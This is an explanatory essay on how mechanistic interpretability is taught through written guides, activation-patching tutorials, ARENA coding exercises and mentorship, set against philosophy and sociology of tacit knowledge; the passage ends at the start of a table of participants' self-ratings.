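# Written guides, exercises and mentorship in teaching mechanistic interpretability

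## What mechanistic interpretability is, and which parts of it are hard to write down

Mechanistic interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour using its internals. These are its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design how a model learns, but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers want to understand these mechanisms so that they can predict what a model will do, monitor it for signs of danger and change it.

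Since 2021, mechanistic interpretability researchers have tried to write down how they work, in technique guides, coding exercises, lists of open problems and advice on the research process. Many newcomers still learn by working under someone more experienced. How far the written material could replace supervision depends on what kind of knowledge the research requires. Philosophers and sociologists of science were asking the same question about other sciences decades earlier.

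### From text to activations to a prediction

Most of the teaching material concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it for people with no background in machine learning. The model first splits text into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention lets each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron further processes the vector at each position. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. A final step converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into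 probabilities. The software uses those probabilities to choose the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The vector at a given layer and position is an activation, and so is the value of a single neuron. A researcher who has the weights can print all of these activations, but they are unlabeled, and reading them neuron by neuron reveals little because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

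Neel Nanda, a researcher who has written much of the field's teaching material, compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form in a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into steps: divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal, and go back if it fails. Researchers can also start with a concept they suspect the model uses and look for the components that correspond to it. They are often looking for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For instance, one small transformer had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) with a method based on Fourier transforms. No human would use that method for the job, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

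### Running a technique, and the judgements around it

Much of the written instruction covers a few techniques. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active units that people may be able to interpret. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards a trait or topic. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run to see whether the output changes.

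Software has made all of this much easier to do. *MURANO* (2026) describes a package that lets a researcher combine several such methods in a single experiment. In PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built, a user can run a patch just by dragging one cell of a grid onto another.

A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before designing their tool showed what the software leaves to the researcher. Thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, used a coding notebook to run the logit lens, which shows the tokens closest to the model's state at each layer. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's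 final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to get from this result to "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the barrier was designing experiments, not the technique. This is slightly stronger than their evidence supports, since the students also struggled with the Python code and were thirteen philosophers at a summer school, not trainee researchers. But the finished tool, PatchLens, needs no code, and its guided lessons still supply the hypothesis and the interpretation before the learner runs anything. In a later trial with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens ran their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an established teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive.

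A working researcher has to supply those missing pieces alone, starting with a question whose answer would teach them something about the model beyond one prompt. Practitioners call the judgement behind such open-ended choices research taste. The researcher also has to choose a comparison for the result. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on using probes in live systems, repeats a warning from earlier work that a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer out of the model. High accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels.

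Deciding whether to believe a result is harder, and experienced researchers get it wrong too. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used activation patching to identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that picks out the right name to complete a sentence. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, notes that Wang and colleagues did not state theirs. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues showed that one form of patching can single out a direction in the activations on which the behaviour may not depend. This does not prove the GPT-2 circuit wrong, but it shows that a technique can run correctly and still produce an interpretability illusion, a result that seems to show how a model works but does not support that conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a single unstable estimate of a circuit can inspire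 unwarranted confidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that because the field has no unified way of evaluating explanations, its results rest on human interpretation.

Researchers also cannot tell from the output when to stop. An analysis may find one real pathway and miss others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this makes it hard to tell whether the computation found is sufficient or only one of several working together. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a patch with no effect helps a researcher plan the next experiment, but a learner cannot tell whether the result is real or comes from a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

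### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is know-how that someone has set down in text, code or exercises so that others can use it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge", wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

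The standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that intellectual skills work the same way. Doctors recognise diseases, and taxonomists recognise insects, from patterns of small signs that they could not fully list, and they learn to do this by practising under a teacher.

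This was a philosopher's argument from examples. Harry Collins, a sociologist, went to see what happened when laboratories tried to copy one another's equipment.

### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much more than half that pressure. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government establishments and five in university departments, that had built one or were trying to. He toured them and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

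In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or the movement of staff. Collins drew twelve such links between laboratories, and in four of them a person had gone to work elsewhere for a time. Visitors often failed after going home, then phoned or visited again. Twice, someone tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

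Part of the explanation is that the experts did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

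Another part is secrecy. The university laboratories saw each other as competitors and often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the failure of written instructions in this case does not show that nobody could have written adequate ones. Collins mentioned a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning the authors, and he did not yet know how the attempt would end. He also conceded that a brand-new experimental field was untypical of science and unusually well suited to his argument.

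A faithful copy of an interpretability experiment should fail less often than a faithful copy of a laser, because code can be copied exactly. But failure is harder for a beginner to see in interpretability, because a laser either fires or doesn't, while an interpretability experiment nearly always produces a plausible plot.

For that reason Collins's later case is the closer parallel. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for an extraordinarily long time, and no Western laboratory could reproduce their figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group in Glasgow that finally did so in June 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. The group picked up practical tricks, such as hanging the crystal on a much shorter thread, but its leader said the main lesson was patience. The Glasgow physicists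 used to accept a value after a morning of consistent runs, while their Russian visitor would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before believing such a number. The visits also convinced the group that the Moscow results were genuine, well before they had seen one for themselves, and that kept them going through months of failure.

### Why know-how stays off the page

Know-how can be missing from a guide for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

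Some tacit knowledge perhaps cannot be written down at all. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, and Collins adds the ability to produce acceptable sentences in one's native language, but philosophers disagree even about these cases. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, finds that Polanyi moved between a weak claim, that people can follow rules without being able to state them, and a strong one, that nobody could ever state them. It also gives an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that if someone knows how to do a thing, there must be an answer to the question of how it is done, so "tacit knowledge" may only stand in for an explanation that psychologists have yet to find. Interpretability involves hardly any bodily skill, so the most convincing examples of the strong claim don't apply to it.

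Much know-how has not been written down but could be if someone made the effort. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. The short thread in Moscow is an example. Nobody was hiding it, but the expert did not realise that others needed to be told, and the others did not know to ask. Once somebody notices such a gap, a paragraph can fill it. For example, Collins proposed that each paper note how many attempts the result had taken and how many it still takes.

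Other knowledge is already in print, but readers cannot use it until they have practised. Polanyi's example is the medical textbook, whose lists of symptoms are useless to students who have not learned to apply them at the bedside. The warning about probes is probably knowledge of this kind. A newcomer can read it, agree with it, and a week later fail to notice the same problem in their own probe. A longer guide would not help much, but an exercise or a colleague who looks at the plot might.

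### The written material from 2017 to 2026

- **2017 to 2020.** The online journal *Distill* published studies that visualised what parts of image-recognition networks respond to, and from 2020 the "Circuits" articles, which described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Barez and colleagues trace the modern field to this work.
- **2021.** *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* carried the approach over to language models. It opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish their work and where they also posted a set of exercises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends the Thread to readers who want the foundational research.
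- **2022.** Nanda and Bloom released TransformerLens, a code library that became widely used for this research. At the end of the year Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems for newcomers.
- **2023 and 2024.** Researchers published guides to activation patching. Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, an undated page from the field's early teaching material, cover the mathematics and coding a beginner needs. They have the reader build a working copy of GPT-2 in a notebook whose tests check the code, and then advise starting on research ideas without waiting to learn every useful skill.
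- **2025.** Sharkey and colleagues brought out their review of open problems in January. Nanda wrote guides to the research process itself, and by then the ARENA course in London was teaching from public coding exercises.
- **2026.** In November Barez and colleagues released notebooks alongside their survey that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers, and Lincroft and colleagues presented PatchLens, in which teachers can write guided experiments without any code.

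## Instructions for one technique: the guides to activation patching

Activation patching is probably the part of mechanistic interpretability best suited to written instruction. It is one procedure with a few settings, researchers have run it on the same example sentence for years, and two papers from 2023 and 2024 are almost entirely about how to run it and interpret the results.

### One patch, step by step

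The example sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own way of selecting which earlier positions to draw on. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, "S-Inhibition" heads then turn attention away from the repeated name, and "Name Mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

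To find out whether a particular head matters, a researcher runs the model three times, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the sentence and save the output of every head.
2. **Corrupted run.** Change the sentence so that the right answer changes. Replacing the second "John" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the answer becomes "John".
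3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

The researcher then measures how far the patch moved the model back towards "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". To make results comparable, researchers normalise it:

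score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In an invented example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. The score is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so patching this head alone restores a quarter of the behaviour. If patching another head lowered the logit difference to −3.6, its score would be −0.1, which would suggest that the head normally works against the right answer.

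GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The researcher repeats the patched run for each one, averages the results over many pairs of sentences, and looks for heads where patching has an unusually large effect. This finds only heads involved in whatever differs between the two sentences in a pair. A head that just helps the model predict that a name comes next would act the same way in both, so patching it would change nothing.

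### How to corrupt the sentence and what to measure

By 2023 nearly every paper used its own version of this procedure. Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic comparison they knew of and found that the choice of version could change which components looked important.

They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token replacement swaps key words for similar ones, as above, while Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the key words. Meng and colleagues used noise in an influential 2022 study of how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and located the recall in the model's early and middle multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda got a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and hardly any peak with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper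 peak, so they did not conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak.

Whichever measure Zhang and Nanda used, noise and replacement also picked out different sets of heads in the Mary and John circuit, and noise made one early head that helps with the task look harmful. They counted a head as detected if its effect over 500 sentences was at least two standard deviations from the average. The Name Movers' attention may explain the difference. On clean sentences, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacement preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise the heads split their attention, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. So noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought the score back to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

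The choice of measure matters because some heads in this circuit lower the chance of the right answer, and they are hard to detect using probability, which cannot fall below zero. After replacement, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from the variation between heads. Using logit difference identified both known harmful heads, but using probability identified only one.

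The choice of word also mattered, since changing the second "John" missed most of the three Name Movers, while changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every method. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens wherever possible, measuring logit difference, and trying different words. They also advised patching single layers before several neighbouring layers at once, since group patches typically produced peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

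### Restoring an activation and breaking one

Zhang and Nanda tested only patches from the clean run into the corrupted one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why patching in the other direction can give different results. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour.

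When two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which produces the output, the circuit is an AND if C needs both and an OR if either is enough.

| Circuit | Restoring one component in the corrupted run | Breaking one component in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | Only C has an effect | A, B and C each have an effect |
| C needs A or B | A, B and C each have an effect | Only C has an effect |

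Restoring A has no effect in the AND case because B is still corrupted, and breaking A has no effect in the OR case because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components without any sign of a problem.

Both patterns occur in real models. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND. Backup heads behave like an OR. When a researcher disables a Name Mover, another head that is normally inactive performs part of its function, so the Name Mover looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining effect is usually large enough to notice.

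The guide's explanation of noising in an OR circuit mistakenly uses "denoising" twice where it should use "noising". Readers who have followed the AND case can correct this themselves, but someone new to the distinction might need to ask a colleague.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, but warn that it can make a damaging patch look helpful. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model lowers that answer's score and raises the logit difference. They advise checking each answer's score separately and using several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

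### Which decisions remain with the reader

Together, the two guides teach a newcomer how to corrupt a prompt, what to measure, and which direction of patching supports which claim. They also give an order of work, from large pieces such as the whole residual stream to smaller ones, and then to path patching, which changes a single connection between two components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt while exploring. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, breaking every component outside it, and checking that the behaviour survives. They refer readers to the ARENA course's coding exercises for practice.

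The largest decision the guides leave open is the choice of corrupted prompt. For the Mary and John task, Heimersheim and Nanda give a table of possible changes and what each would reveal. Exchanging the positions of the two names, for instance, traces which name is the answer but not where it stood. A researcher studying a new behaviour has to make such a table alone, which requires some idea of how the model might be doing the task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of corruption, one that changes the symbol labelling the correct option and one that changes the option's content.

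The guides also set no threshold for when a circuit is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They also describe harmful heads as an unsolved problem, because a researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may appear to have explained everything.

### The subspace illusion

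The patches described so far replace a component's whole output. Researchers often want to find the direction within an activation that carries one piece of information, such as which name came first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can have this effect even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation.

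Their smallest example is a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units:

- H1 holds a copy of the input, but the output ignores it.
- H2 is always 0. The output would respond to it with a weight of 2 if it ever changed.
- H3 holds a copy of the input and passes it to the output with a weight of 1.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Copying H3 from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between H1 and H2 instead spreads the difference of 4 in H1 equally over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is also 5 (2 × 2 + 1), but the signal has travelled through H2, which is never active in a normal run.

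Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers because Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly to the task. They trained a direction there to represent the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the logit difference by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

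A direction they trained in the residual stream did much better. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, where a reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the other name. The reduction was 127.5% without the direction's apparently irrelevant part, and 123.6% when the whole residual stream at that position was patched. Every update at that position goes into the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommended patching directions at such bottlenecks, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its method.

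Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They got nearly the same measurements but rejected the word "illusion", arguing that a direction that opens an unused route is a real discovery about the network's geometry. They also doubted that the MLP result showed much, because the patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several components contribute to the answer in such circuits, so a single one that shifts the logit difference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A further objection seems stronger because it concerns a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and it probably would not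 have worked on any others.

The most technical objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Wu and colleagues applied it to H3, the unit that carries the signal. After they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching moved the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than before, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to full length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic then gives 5 again. The diagonal direction also gives 5 after trimming and rescaling, so the argument can't be settled with this small network. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their labels for the network's directions are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the suspect direction the faithful one. They argue that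 no such rotation is available in GPT-2 without mixing different components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to handle the problem without agreeing on the word. They compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself transmits there. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and training that rewards a larger effect will favor such parts. When they changed only the objective of DAS, to match the whole patch's effect instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess disappeared.

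By this standard, the MLP direction is clearly suspect, since patching it gives 46.7% and patching the whole activation gives −8%. The residual-stream direction also exceeds its whole-activation patch, at 140.7% against 123.6%, but the network itself produces most of the direction's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that whether to call the excess an illusion remains a matter of interpretation. A newcomer can report both patches without taking a position on that question.

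### Advice from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers keep the basic procedure but call for more checks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions, including DAS, push activations outside the range the model normally produces. This may be harmless or may switch on hidden pathways, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) counts only the part of a learned direction's effect that exceeds what random directions and other baseline patches achieve.

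Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, return to the Mary and John circuit with a question that patching one head at a time generally cannot answer: does a head's effect stay the same if an earlier head changes? Their test needs four measurements of the output: with neither head changed, with each changed alone while the other is held fixed, and with both changed. The interaction is

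both − A alone − B alone + neither

If the two effects add up, the interaction is zero. If a circuit's output is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for an AND circuit and 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for an OR circuit. For S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers, the interaction was typically only 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, though it could be several times larger in individual cases. This result is reassuring about one much-studied circuit, but Kadu and colleagues treat it as exploratory because their comparison with heads that play no known part in the task was inconclusive.

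Other advice covers writing up results. The 2026 paper *Position* checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. It recommends that researchers list their assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that they specify the quantity they are estimating and the rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out.

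Patching every component is slow on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends finding candidates with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and then confirming them with exact patching.

Attribution graphs involve a similar division of labour, applied to features, the active units of a trained interpretability tool. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the researcher builds a graph by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate them using a few active features, and adding an error term for whatever the transcoders get wrong on the given prompt. The researcher then computes an estimate of how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and removes the weak links. This takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes for the models in that study. Interpreting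 the graph takes longer. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from it.

A graph of this kind describes a substitute model, so its links are hypotheses about the original. Researchers usually hold the attention patterns fixed while building it, so the graph cannot explain why a head attended where it did. The error terms can also matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier feature circuits that were small enough to interpret but scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, and removing the error terms severely disrupted the model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds graphs for image generators, tests them by removing features from the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69 across three models, which is high enough for the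 graphs to suggest experiments, but researchers still need to run them.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are harder to patch, because every token they generate depends on all the earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) works with whole sentences instead. It replaces a sentence with one that means something different, lets the model continue 100 times and compares the final answers. In a separate test, it blocks attention to a sentence to see which later sentences change. Studies that patch activations still have to choose which tokens to patch. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches the tokens of the question, "filler" tokens such as line breaks, or both, and had to define filler differently for each of two models.

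## Exercises with tests: the ARENA course

Readers of the patching guides still need somewhere to practise the procedure. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) provides free online coding exercises, which up to about 30 people at a time also work through with teachers in London.

### The public material

The exercises that Anthropic's researchers posted on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021 need only pen and paper. In one, the reader writes down the weights that would make an attention head copy four numbers from one part of a vector to another. ARENA's exercises are in Python, so a computer can check the answers.

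O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran the second London course in 2023, drew on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and on a boot camp by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Much of the interpretability chapter came from Nanda's open-source notebooks. The material has since grown a great deal. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026), who was studying the material alone, listed 33 sets of exercises in five chapters.

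Twelve of these sets are on interpretability. The learner first builds a transformer from scratch and then examines attention heads. Later sets cover topics including linear probes, SAEs, the Mary and John circuit, and the network that learned modular addition. The remaining chapters teach the basics of neural networks, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and, since 2026, other safety topics under the name "alignment science".

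### One exercise: finding induction heads

An exercise usually has an explanation, a function whose body the learner writes, a test that checks the function, and a solution. The material on finding induction heads, in the second interpretability set, follows this format.

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mary Smith" has already appeared and "Mary" appears again, the head attends from the new "Mary" to "Smith" and makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" next. To isolate this behaviour, researchers give the model a list of random tokens followed by the same list. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

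**Function.** The learner writes code that takes a head's attention pattern, a grid of how much each position attends to each earlier one, and returns a single score. If each copy has n tokens, the token at position i in the second copy also appeared at position i − n. The token that followed it that time is at i − n + 1. So:

induction score = average attention from position i to position i − n + 1, over the second copy

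Suppose the sequence is "tree, seven, blue, of, tree, seven, blue, of", with positions numbered from 0. The second "tree" is at position 4, and the score counts its attention to position 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, which is "seven". If the attention counted for the four positions in the second copy is 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the head's score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions would score 0.16 on this short sequence but only about 0.01 with 50 tokens in each copy, so longer sequences separate the two heads more clearly.

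**Test.** The simplest kind of test runs the learner's function on an invented attention pattern with a known score and compares the two numbers.

Learners can compare their code with the author's solution. They then run the function on every head in a small model and list the heads that score above a cut-off such as 0.4.

### What passing the test proves

Passing a test shows that the function computes what the exercise specified, at least on the inputs in the test. Patel's *Induction heads* describes a mistake that a test on an invented pattern would probably have caught. Patel coded the same kind of search from scratch and announced that it had recovered all five of the published induction heads in GPT-2 small, then noticed two hours later that the scoring formula was off by one. A formula that uses i − n, for example, rewards heads that look back at the earlier copy of the same token,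 which is a different behaviour. The mistake had been hard to see because the results matched the published list.

Passing the tests does not show that a head with a high score is an induction head. A teaching page from the Bau Lab, a university research group, formally defines an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence. The score measures only prefix matching, which concerns where the head attends. The other property, copying, means that the head makes the token it attends to a more likely output. A head could attend to the right token without copying it, so the researcher also has to measure the head's effect on the output.

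The cut-off also needs justification. In *Observing and Validating Induction heads in SOLU-8l-old*, poppingtonic compared the scores in another small model with those in GPT-2 small and left open whether the method is reproducible.

Random tokens also reveal only part of what such heads do. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy tokens (token heads) from heads that copy meanings (concept heads). In the language model Llama-2-7b, removing the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, while removing the concept heads made it worse at translating and at naming synonyms and antonyms. Removing either group made little difference to copying ordinary English words. A search that uses random tokens would tend to miss the concept heads. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has appeared more than once before, some induction heads also use the words before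 the earlier occurrences to select which one to follow. In a random sequence, most tokens occur only once per copy, so there is usually only one earlier occurrence to follow.

A learner can pass the test without thinking about any of this, because the author has already chosen the question, the input and the measure. Choosing the random sequence is equivalent to choosing a corrupted prompt in patching. The exercise gives the learner one good example of such a choice, and practice in carrying it out.

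### How a paper becomes a set of exercises

*How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of the main writers of the exercises, describes the process. The writer reproduces a paper's main results in a notebook, starting from existing code if there is any, and explains whatever was confusing. The writer then splits the code so that each exercise tests one idea. For example, reproducing the Mary and John circuit required several kinds of path patching, so the exercises begin with the simplest kind. Each section should end with a plot or some model output, because passing a test is not very satisfying on its own.

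Anything the writer got stuck on will probably become a hint. This is a good way to capture the kind of knowledge that Collins found missing from papers, because the writer takes notes while still learning the method.

The post points out that the writer and the student are in similar positions. The one large difference is that the writer had to work out which ideas the replication needed and in what order, while the student receives them in order.

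The format also influences which topics get exercises. The writer wanted active areas of research that teach both theory and coding without needing much computing power. The writer left out a method that the post calls causal tracing, partly because little research was using it. The writer also expected students to find it unsatisfying, since it involves carefully executing an exact algorithm and contains few new ideas. This method was probably causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's procedure for testing an explanation of a model, because the post mentions Redwood's work on a model that checks brackets. Leaving out something dull is reasonable if students have to stay motivated for weeks, but careful checking is a large part of good interpretability research, and this criterion makes exercises on it less likely.

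Some of the newer exercises do teach students to be skeptical. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, announced the 2026 additions in *New ARENA material*. In one exercise, a steering experiment has failed and the student has to find out what went wrong inside the model. In another set, students investigate whether a model that appears to misbehave is misaligned or has misunderstood its task. These exercises are closer to research, although the student knows from the start that there is a fault to find.

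ARENA's monthly algorithmic problems give less guidance. They inspired the Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which follow the same format. The solver receives a small trained network, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and has to work out the algorithm it uses. The solver isn't given the steps, but knows what task the network performs and that the network is small enough to understand.

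### Five weeks in London

The in-person course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that also houses several research organisations. The *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, for a course planned for October and November 2026, gives this schedule:

- **Week 0 (optional):** the basics of neural networks
- **Week 1:** transformers and interpretability
- **Week 2:** reinforcement learning
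- **Week 3:** evaluations
- **Week 4:** a final project

Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications and took 27 people, 26 of whom finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

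On a typical day, participants attend a morning lecture and then work through exercises in pairs. They rate each day's pairing on a short form, and the organisers use an algorithm to choose partners who should work well together. A pair that gets stuck can ask a teaching assistant for help on Slack. Many participants in ARENA 8.0 praised the assistants, but about ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, most often for going too fast.

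The assistants give quick, expert help, but mostly with problems that already have a written solution. In the last week, participants instead choose a paper to try to replicate or propose a well-defined project of their own. Some projects from the 2023 course went well beyond replication. One group, for example, studied how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal. Several participants continued their projects long after the course ended. O'Rourke and McDougall described four projects that particularly impressed them, but three had named mentors, so the four are weak evidence of what people can do after the exercises alone.

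### What participants reported

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before the course and on its last day. It also asks how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
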